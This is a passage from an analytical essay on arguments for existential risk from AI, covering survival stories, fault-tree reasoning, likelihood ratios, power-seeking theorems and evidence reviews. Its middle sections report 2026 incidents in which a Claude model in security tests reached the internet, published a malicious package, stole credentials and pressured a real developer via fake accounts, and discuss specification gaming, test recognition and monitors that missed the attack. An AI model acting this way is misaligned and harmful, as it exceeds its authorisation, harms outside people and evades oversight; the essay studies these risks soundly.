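Their original limit on a conclusion's uncertainty was the sum of the premises' uncertainties. We can lower this limit by multiplying each premise's uncertainty by its essentialness before adding. In their telephone survey, the cautious conclusion that at least 600 people are Democrats can be false only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong, so each answer has an essentialness of 1/30. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, the plain sum is 6.29, which is no use as a limit because a probability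 can't exceed 1. Dividing by 30 gives 0.21, so the conclusion is at least 79% probable, however the mistakes are related.

### Claims that fail together

Suppose three claims each have a 50% chance of being true. If they are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three are true and an 87.5% chance that at least one is. If they all rest on a single fact, they are either all true or all false, and both chances are 50%. Shared dependence therefore makes an argument in series, which needs every claim, more probable and an argument with parallel routes, which needs only one, less probable.

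Engineers worry about common causes because they can disable a system and its backup together. If the mains fail on 1% of days and the generator independently fails to start 5% of the time, the ventilator loses both on 0.05% of days. But if half of the mains failures come from floods that also disable the generator, it loses both on at least 0.5% of days, which is ten times as often.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, lists six protective measures from the Covid pandemic. Governments controlled border closures and the isolation of new arrivals, households controlled two kinds of distancing, and individuals controlled handwashing and masks. A government that can't organise border checks may also fail to isolate arrivals, though its citizens can still wash their hands. Someone who treats the six measures as independent will therefore be too confident in them.

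A person's evidence for two claims can also come from the same source, even when the claims have no common cause in the world. Carlsmith makes this point in his replies to Soares, published in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. How hard it is to align AI seems to have little to do with how soon AI arrives. But somebody might believe both that alignment is hard and that AI is near because Yudkowsky says so. If Yudkowsky turned out to be a poor judge of AI, both beliefs would lose support.

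Carlsmith also suggests that very fast AI progress and a generally incompetent civilisation could link several of his premises. He was considering a higher probability for premise 5 because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may largely be the ones in which it goes on to disempower everyone.

### Two premises and four survival stories

The two-premise argument of Cappelen and colleagues, that AI will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, shows how many failure points a short list can contain. Its authors describe four "survival stories", each of which makes one premise false:

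- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Either plateau defeats the first premise, and either alignment or oversight defeats the second. The argument succeeds only if all four stories fail, so it has four minimal cut sets even though it has two premises.

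Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident prevention. Each slice is a layer of safety with holes in it, and disaster happens only if every layer fails. They see a different challenge to each layer. AI research is attracting a lot of money and talent, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban needs the cooperation of the whole world, while each country gains by continuing. AI systems will probably compete with people for resources, and people plan to control them. Oversight has to become more reliable as AI systems become more powerful, and the paper considers a period of a few thousand years.

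Cappelen and colleagues estimate the probability that all four stories fail by chaining conditional probabilities, and they repeat the estimate for several imaginary readers. The middle columns below show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
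| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues attribute this ratio to the chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three. They think the challenges rule out the strong optimist's figures, and they conclude that humanity has at least a 5% chance of being destroyed. They point out that even a reader who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% needs to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75% to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

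That last calculation holds however many stories there are. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is less secure, because it comes from giving each of four stories a probability of 50% and multiplying. If we merged the plateaus into one story and gave it 50%, the result would be 12.5%. If we added a fifth story at 50%, it would be 3.1%, which is below the 5% threshold.

Grossi adds a catch-all story for every way of surviving that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance of being true halves the chance of destruction to 3.125%. If people then discovered that it contained four separate stories and gave each of them 50%, the chance of destruction would fall to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number. But the drop to 0.39% comes from careless splitting. A reader who still gave the catch-all 50% would have to give each of the four stories about 16%,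 if she considered them equally likely and independent.

He is more convincing about dependence between the layers. People will probably use AI to supervise AI, and if alignment fails, they can't trust the supervisors. Oversight is then less likely to work when humanity needs it. By his calculation, this raises the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 9.4%, and treating a research ban as another form of oversight raises it to 10.4%. The exact figures are doubtful. He gives alignment a 50% chance and assumes that oversight by AI works whenever alignment succeeds, so oversight by AI should have at least a 50% chance, but he gives it only 25%. Cappelen and colleagues also asked for the chance of oversight given that alignment has failed, so a reader who answered their question properly has already allowed for the problem. But a reader could easily think about oversight in general instead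 and overestimate its chance of working.

Strengthening one layer can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a powerful AI in 2030 that would have destroyed a small city if a safety technology had not stopped it. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts AI research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, AI research might have been banned. Grossi describes the opposite danger. A frightening accident leads to an attempted ban, and research loses funding. A powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people understand it less well than if research had continued.

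### Missing stories and hidden steps

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. Many superhuman AI systems, most of them hostile to human goals, could keep one another in check. People could then survive even though AI had not stopped improving, the systems were not aligned, and nobody was detecting or disabling them. Cappelen and colleagues had classified a stable conflict between AI systems as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that this classification helps only if the forecaster had such cases in mind when she estimated the chance of oversight. For the same reason, he doesn't think a catch-all story solves the problem.

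If a list of survival stories is incomplete, the chance that they all fail is an upper bound on the chance of destruction. An argument like Carlsmith's describes only one kind of route to catastrophe, so the chance that its premises are all true is a lower bound. Dung recommends using both methods to find a range. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. However, the two estimates have to concern the same event, and Carlsmith's argument is about catastrophe by 2070, while the survival stories cover a few thousand years.

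In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept Dung's fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound. They say their four stories are a useful way to divide up the future, not the only correct one. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or trouble with a babysitter. Some other reason is possible, but it would be surprising. The comparison is generous to their method, because people know from experience why guests cancel but have no such experience of civilisations surviving extremely powerful AI.

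In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc looks for a weak point in Cappelen and colleagues' case for doubting that alignment will save humanity. Cappelen and colleagues argue that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human ones and will find power useful for almost any goal. Svarc accepts that this may produce conflict but denies that it shows AI would destroy anyone. Countries have conflicting goals too, and a father may want enough money and influence to look after his children without wanting as much as he can get. The argument also needs the claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI would do best to pursue power even if this destroyed humanity. If that claim is false, the conflict of goals provides much less reason to expect destruction.

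Cappelen and colleagues answer that countries deter one another because they are roughly comparable in power, and that a far more powerful AI would have less to fear from people. They also say that they meant only to lower the probability that alignment will succeed, not to prove that it will fail. This makes their position easier to defend, but it also means that the challenge to alignment supports a smaller part of the final estimate than a reader might suppose.

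### One route to catastrophe or many

Carlsmith describes the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound, and he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all the premises. He also writes that he would worry much less if he learned that one of the premises was false. These remarks are consistent, because his figures give about a 95% chance that at least one premise is false. If those cases add one or two percentage points to the total risk, the chance of catastrophe given a false premise is only about 1% or 2%, compared with 6% or 7% overall.

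In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argues that almost any story in which AI takes power from humanity will include great damage, the disempowerment of nearly everyone, and a loss that counts as an existential catastrophe. If a premise about one of these is false, the conclusion is false too. The exceptions he sees mostly involve the premises about incentives and the difficulty of alignment. Scientists might build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. Alignment might be easy and people might still botch it. A system nobody wanted to deploy might get out by accident. Carlsmith does not think such cases make up anywhere near half of the risk.

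The first premise, on timing, shows that a removal test needs a precisely stated conclusion. If APS systems don't become feasible by 2070, they can't cause a catastrophe by 2070, but they could cause one in 2080. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AI that matches people's general abilities came after 2070, presumably because there would be more time to prepare. He thinks a delay would reduce the long-term danger but not remove it.

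Soares expects somewhat more risk from surprising violations of Carlsmith's conditions, but his main disagreement is that he thinks most possible futures end in ruin. He thinks survival requires a good technical solution, competent AI developers and coordination between countries, among other things. On this view, catastrophe could happen in many ways, so a critic who rules out one of them has not shown that humanity is safe.

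Soares admits that his requirements overlap, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination. He also thinks they all depend on how competent humanity is, so if people solved one of the problems, he would expect them to do better on the rest. However many requirements he lists, he therefore puts the chance of survival at no less than the chance that he is wrong about human competence. This makes his argument less robust than its many requirements make it seem. By his own account, people rapidly becoming more competent at handling AI could undermine the whole case.

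Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, makes the related objection that the six premises lead readers to ask whether some particular system, or group of systems, will disempower humanity. He thinks they should ask whether humanity will reach a state in which no developer anywhere deploys such a system. Until then, each new developer is another chance for things to go wrong, and he thinks people struggle to account for this when they estimate the probability of each premise separately. He compares the problem to a board game, in which players aim for positions that make winning likely instead of only trying to avoid defeat. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a state matters, but he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI or disasters unrelated to AI.

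Lifland's own figures for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 30%, and he expected to put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. That leaves 5 to 10 percentage points for cases in which at least one premise is false, so the chance of catastrophe in those cases is roughly 7–14%. The premises are therefore less critical for Lifland than for Carlsmith. Part of the difference arises because Lifland's conclusion, unlike Carlsmith's, isn't limited to AI that seeks power.

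Vredenburgh, commenting on the survival stories, observes that people debating AI usually start by assuming that humanity survives and then look for ways it might not. Cappelen and colleagues start by assuming destruction and look for ways out. The two approaches can give the same answer if their lists of routes are complete and their probabilities are coherent. An incomplete list makes the risk look too low with the first approach and too high with the second.

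### Regrouping the claims

If we merge the two premises of Cappelen and colleagues into "AI will become extremely powerful and destroy humanity", any one of their four survival stories would still make the conclusion false. Minimal cut sets stay the same under this kind of regrouping because they depend on how events lead to the conclusion, not on how an author numbers the sentences.

The cut sets depend on which basic events the analyst chooses. Cappelen and colleagues concede in a footnote that the line between the two plateaus is blurred, because scientific progress itself needs funding and a supportive culture. Merging the plateaus would reduce the four stories to three, while Dung's addition raises the number to five. The number of cut sets therefore fails the rewriting test, just as the number of premises does. The chance that at least one story comes true passes the test, provided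 that the estimates are coherent and the stories cover the same futures.

The removal test also gives a stable answer for each claim, because P(C | not A) doesn't depend on what else is on the list. But some ways of writing the list make the answer less useful. Suppose an author merges the claims about consciousness and planning. The merged premise is false if either half is false, so a reader who supposes it false has to average a world in which the danger is unchanged with one in which it has almost gone. It makes sense to keep splitting premises until, for each one, all the likely ways it could be false would leave the conclusion about equally probable. Splitting "engineers will build APS systems" into "APS systems or rain" and "APS systems or no rain" doesn't help, because each half can be false only if there are no APS systems.

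### Measures of confidence in safety arguments

Engineers who write safety cases have tried to calculate the strength of an argument from its structure. A typical safety case has a main claim at the top, such as "this system is safe", supported by smaller claims and then by evidence at the bottom. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve techniques for working out how much confidence the top claim deserves in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA report, 2016; journal article, 2017). They found counterexamples to nine, and had no suitable worked example to build on for the other three.

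Some techniques hid a fatal weakness. If a safety case has 20 claims about separate hazards and 19 of them have strong evidence, the average confidence can be high even with almost no evidence for the last one. In another example, the system was safe only if the engineers had a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A removal test would have immediately identified the hazard list as a failure point.

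A confidence score can depend on arbitrary choices about how to divide a claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with two claims, one at 95% confidence and the other at 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If an engineer splits the first claim into ten parts and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new about the system.

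The evidence for the techniques was thin. Most of their inventors offered only an example with a plausible result. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, and another surveyed 21 safety experts, of whom 13 agreed that its technique would lead to more accurate assessments.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the splitting example contrived because, if engineers divide a set of tests into ten smaller sets, each should inspire less confidence than the whole, so the average should not jump. A careful assessor would lower the figures accordingly, but people often fail to adjust them when someone divides a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer to the hidden weakness. Their assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound, and stop if any necessary claim is not credible. They calculate only after this step, and they also multiply by their confidence in conditions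 such as the hazard list being complete. If their confidence in that condition were 0.01%, their confidence in the system's safety would fall to almost nothing.

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplying the confidence in all the claims, or adding up the doubts. They no longer recommend either rule in general, because both give very low confidence in the main conclusion of a large argument and take little account of the argument's structure. They now choose a formula according to why there are several claims. They use one formula for claims about different hazards and another for different kinds of evidence against the same hazard. With the second formula, confidence can rise as evidence accumulates.

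Their first step would be hard to apply to AI risk. An assessor can refuse to approve an aircraft until every necessary claim is credible enough to accept as true. Carlsmith gives two of his six premises only a 40% chance but still thinks the argument is a good reason to worry.

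## Weighing the evidence for each claim

A premise on Carlsmith's list can be well supported in one part and barely supported in another, so a reader has to decide how finely to divide the argument before weighing the evidence. A workable rule is to split a claim until each part has its own body of evidence.

### How far to split

Carlsmith's first premise is that APS systems will become possible and affordable by 2070. Tests of hacking or scientific skill are evidence about advanced capability. Records of AI agents working alone for hours are evidence about planning, and the price of computing is evidence about cost. Any of these could change a lot while the others stayed the same, so the premise is worth splitting. (The reader also has to keep the claim that all the properties come together in one system.)

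Further splits soon stop being useful. "AI systems trained in odd-numbered years will be able to plan" and "AI systems trained in even-numbered years will be able to plan" are different claims, but any evidence for one is equally good evidence for the other. Like Friedman's rule for counting laws, this way of splitting depends on what evidence people have, so the number of parts changes as research continues. That would be a serious fault in a measure of robustness, but it is harmless here because the parts only help the reader organise the evidence, and nobody draws a conclusion from how many there are.

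Merging two claims into one premise can hide the weakness of one behind the strength of the other. Suppose a premise is that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people give them and will do so badly enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have documented dozens of cases of the first half and none of the second. A reader who gives the first half a probability of 98%, and the second half 20% if the first is true, should give the merged claim just under 20%. But a long list of references would make the merged claim look much stronger, even though nearly all of them support the half that few people dispute. Merging is less of a problem when either half would be enough for the argument, because the argument can then rely on the strong half alone.

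### Likelihood ratios

To judge how strongly an observation supports a claim, a reader can compare how probable the observation would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. For an observation E and a claim H, the likelihood ratio is

P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H).

A reader can update the odds of a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Carlsmith gave 40% to premise 3, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, which is odds of 2 to 3. Suppose a model breaks the rules in a safety test, and a reader thinks this had a 60% chance of happening if premise 3 is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 4 to 3, and the probability of premise 3 rises to 57%.

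An observation that both sides expected has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind, however alarming it is. Four incidents with a ratio of 2 each would multiply the odds by 16 and raise a probability of 40% to 91%, but only if each incident still has a ratio of 2 once the others are taken into account. If all four came from the same badly configured test, the later ones add much less.

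### Hadshar's review in 2023

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) split Carlsmith's argument in roughly this way. An appendix matches her claims to his premises. She read the literature, built a database of experiments and examples, and interviewed six AI researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk. She acknowledges that she interviewed no sceptics.

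| Carlsmith's premise | Hadshar's claims | Evidence in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | Timelines, capabilities, goal-directedness, situational awareness | Brief look only: limited for goal-directedness, inconclusive for situational awareness |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | No matching claim | Not reviewed |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | Specification gaming | Strong, but not for catastrophic cases |
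| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | Goal misgeneralisation | Weak |
| 4. Some seek power, with high-impact results | Power-seeking | Strong in theory, weak in practice |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity loses power | Disempowerment | Not reviewed |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe | Not reviewed |

Specification gaming means doing what a goal literally says while missing what its designers wanted. For example, OpenAI trained an agent in a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course. The agent scored more by driving in circles, crashing and catching fire, than by finishing the race. Hadshar cites a database with over 70 examples, mostly from games and other artificial settings. A few come from real use, such as a health-care system that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients,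 so the system rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. One experiment found that when the stated goal was flawed, more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes very suddenly, but no example of specification gaming had been catastrophic.

In goal misgeneralisation, a system behaves well in training but has learned a goal that coincides with the intended one only there. Researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Hadshar found this evidence weak because it came from demonstrations, some of which used crude differences between training and testing. Nobody could look inside the agent to check whether it had a goal. Wrong goals are also hard to distinguish from incompetence. A medical system that has learned to call a tumour malignant when there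 is a ruler in the photograph will be bad at diagnosis, and hospitals are unlikely to use it for long.

For power-seeking, she found a strong theoretical case but no convincing real-world example. Overall, she judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

She points out that her claims don't exactly match Carlsmith's. His Premise 3 compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, while her claim is only that some capable systems will develop misaligned goals. Her claim could be true even if safe systems were easy to build, so strong evidence for it is weaker evidence for his.

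The lack of examples of power-seeking in 2023 was weak evidence about future systems. Hadshar suggests that the systems of the time may have lacked the capability or persistence to seek power. If so, people who expected future systems to seek power and people who didn't would both have predicted no examples yet, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. As systems become more capable, their behavior becomes better evidence.

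### The intrusions of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the exercises and left the connection open. Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, and found no others as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts.

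The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Once online, the model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It then opened an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to get into a security company's database.

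Throughout this, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company had changed its view. Its researchers restarted the model from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual results from the incident without the rest of the context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

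Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and biased in reading the evidence. It found no attempt to conceal their actions, no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between models. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. An internal research model, by contrast, stopped when it identified its target as real, though in most reruns it kept going.

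The finding about concealment does not extend to another case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in August. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in that test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm. The Record quotes AISI as seeing signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", which AISI said its own test design had partly enabled.

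Hiding from the people in charge would be concealment in Anthropic's sense, but deceiving an outsider to complete a task would not. The distinction is not perfectly clear, though. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Poor containment explains only how Mythos 5 reached the internet, not why it went on attacking when there was so much evidence that its targets were real. McKerchar makes the sceptical case that containment was the problem in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos. He discusses Anthropic's July disclosure and an earlier one from OpenAI, whose test agent had got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. He sees the OpenAI case as mainly a failure of containment, and Anthropic agrees that its own incidents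 would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

### Capability, planning and awareness

The intrusions are also evidence about premise 1. The runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Mythos 5 overcame repeated obstacles without help. Earlier in the year, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. In 2023, one of Hadshar's interviewees saw no convincing evidence that language models were goal-directed. These systems now plan and persist in completing assigned tasks, whatever "goal" turns out to mean.

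The evidence on awareness is more mixed. The internal research model ran a long and sophisticated investigation into whether the internet it could reach was real, but came to the ridiculous conclusion that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. However, Carlsmith's strategic awareness means understanding what would follow from gaining and keeping power, which is different from knowing whether one is in a test. Mythos 5 clearly understood what money, accounts and stolen credentials would let it do next, but whether it accurately understood the consequences on a larger scale is unknown.

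### Misaligned goals

The case for specification gaming has not weakened since 2023. Anthropic reports that as models advance, it is getting harder to stop them from exploiting flaws in their training tasks. This supports Hadshar's worry that the problem might grow with capability, but does not show whether it will grow enough to cause a catastrophe.

The intrusions also look a little like goal misgeneralisation. Anthropic had never before tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. In this unfamiliar situation, Mythos 5 pursued its task competently in a way that nobody wanted. But Anthropic also found biased reasoning in transcripts from training, so the problem was not confined to new situations. The biased reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training tasks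 did not directly reward it. Anthropic could not identify a single cause. As with the agent in the maze, nobody knows whether the model had learned a wrong goal or was just careless about a good one. The evidence for goal misgeneralisation is better than it was in 2023 but still much weaker than the evidence for specification gaming.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models were willing to do so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Better training could explain the drop, but so could a better ability to recognise tests, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Until somebody can separate the two, the drop is only modest evidence that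 alignment is getting easier.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad offers a different reason for optimism. He thinks the classic examples of misaligned goals involve very simple systems, and that language models understand morality well enough to avoid such mistakes. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

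When a model gives the right answer to an ethical question, it shows that it knows the answer, which an AI programmed with a crude goal might not. The answer is weaker evidence of how the model would act, since a misaligned model with the same knowledge would probably say the same thing. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 talked itself into fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had previously called the practice unethical.

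Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned in a way the company has missed. It gives four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the training process itself, and direct assessment of the models. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely", but only if they don't share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If so, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of current ones would be less reassuring. Anthropic also has an interest in reaching this conclusion.

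### Whether theorems show that AI will seek power

Hadshar rated the theoretical case for power-seeking as strong partly because of formal proofs. Thorstad disputes what those proofs establish, in a paper that first appeared as *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He challenges instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying switched on.

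Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The third and strongest is that many agents will pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He says the argument for catastrophe needs the strongest claim.

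The best-known theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

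Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. Here "tends" means that if one shuffles the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shuffles favour the state with more options as favour the other. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and choose between two other permanent outcomes, and the three outcomes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and staying on is best in the other four.

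Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues' result concerns shutdown, while the argument depends on the claim that agents would disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the agents they study would also take resources from everyone else. In their sense of "power", an agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power, since it wants to be in a good position to save them.

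He also describes a trick that would defeat the threat if the theorem predicted behaviour. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that entering it tends to be the best choice. In the simplified example, three kinds of sheep-counting would beat two outcomes outside. A clever agent would presumably notice that the sheep-counting states are much the same and not be tempted. Counting options is therefore a poor guide to what such an agent would do.

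His most important objection is that shuffling rewards doesn't describe how an agent gets its values. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values gives a mathematically valid reward function, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Developers choose what to train AI systems on, and the 2021 model does not represent learning or training.

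The best reply relies on later theorems. Participants in an older online discussion involving Elstner accepted that the original results cover a range of possible agents and do not show that a given agent will probably seek power. But one of them noted that work by Victoria Krakovna comes closer to showing this for particular agents. Hadshar cites the same line of work, by Krakovna and János Kramár, for the result that agents that learn a goal are likely to seek power. Thorstad expects many of his points to apply to such extensions but examines only the 2021 theorems in detail. The reply therefore somewhat weakens his objection about training, but it does not show that an agent that avoids shutdown would go on to disempower humanity.

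Thorstad also attacks a broader claim than the premise on Carlsmith's list. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would go that far, while premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power and do great damage. A few would be enough if they were capable and nobody stopped them. Theorems about what most reward functions favour don't help much in judging whether that will happen, and observations of real systems may be more useful. Mythos 5 went after money, accounts and credentials because they would help with its task, which is a small-scale example of what instrumental convergence predicts. The intrusions support Thorstad's middle claim, that agents will sometimes pursue power, but don't directly support the strongest one.

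Both parts of Hadshar's entry for power-seeking, "strong in theory, weak in practice", therefore need revising. The theorems support less than they seemed to in 2023, and there is now some empirical evidence.

### Damage, disempowerment and value

The 2026 incidents caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage that premise 4 requires, and they happened in tests run without the usual safeguards. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller failures before any disaster, and thought premise 4 might be false partly because people could respond to these warnings. The incidents alone are therefore weak evidence for or against premise 4, and how people responded to them is more informative.

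Some of the response is encouraging. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in these tests. Anthropic added tests and monitoring, and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate. But the fourth incident happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but a separate set that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because they accepted Mythos 5's biased conclusion that nothing was real.

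Premise 5 has no comparable evidence. No AI system has disempowered a country, let alone humanity, and direct evidence would come too late to be useful. The premise rests on arguments about how quickly AI will improve and how well people can correct their mistakes. The incidents have almost no bearing on premise 6 either, because it is largely about values. Carlsmith gave it 95% while admitting that he had not thought about it much. He doubts that intelligent systems would come to want good things because those things are right. He argues that an AI programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent.

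### If the first two premises are true

Carlsmith gave 65% to premise 1 and 80% to premise 2, so the two together reduced his total by almost half. If a reader grants both and keeps his other figures, the result is

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%,

compared with 5.1% originally. The argument still has six premises, and neither the wording nor the inference has changed.

There is a good case for treating premises 1 and 2 as certain, or nearly so. Premise 1 needs systems that outperform the best humans at *some* set of tasks that bring significant power, and the deadline is more than 40 years away. Given what AI systems can already do, probably only a ban, a war or some very surprising obstacle would make the premise false. Strategic awareness is its least certain part. Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 was that planning and awareness might not be very useful, so that collections of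 specialised tools would handle most tasks. But companies now compete to build agents, and Anthropic already sells a coding product in which the model can act autonomously. A cautious reader who gives each of these two premises 95% gets an overall probability of 8.9%.

But Carlsmith's 2021 reasoning does not imply 9.9% today, because his figure for premise 3 covered every way the first two premises might come true, and we now know a lot about which way it is happening. He remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but capable agents have arrived after about five. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before a system went into use, but Anthropic says that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as it found in Mythos 5. Both points raise the probability of premise 3. On the other hand, today's systems learn from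 human writing and understand what people want far better than the agent in the boat race did, which developers can use in trying to align them.

The net effect of the evidence on premise 3 matters as much as the first two premises do. If those two premises are granted, a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of premise 3 would raise the argument's overall probability from 9.9% to 14.1%, and a ratio of 2 against it would lower that probability to 6.2%. Both calculations hold the probabilities of the later premises fixed, although evidence about alignment would probably change them too.

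Carlsmith's revised estimate of above 10% is close to 9.9%, but this may be a coincidence, since his 2022 note gives no new figures for the separate premises. In a shorter version of the report, he again gives a figure above 10%, but for AI permanently disempowering humanity within his lifetime. He considers it only "more likely than not" that powerful AI agents will become feasible in that time. When he moved to Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote, speaking for himself, that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. That estimate has no deadline and is not limited to power-seeking, so it can't be compared directly with his earlier figures. In a later essay on slowing down AI development, he uses extinction risks of 50% and 60%, but he invented these numbers for a model of a race between two countries.

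## Checking that the key terms keep one meaning

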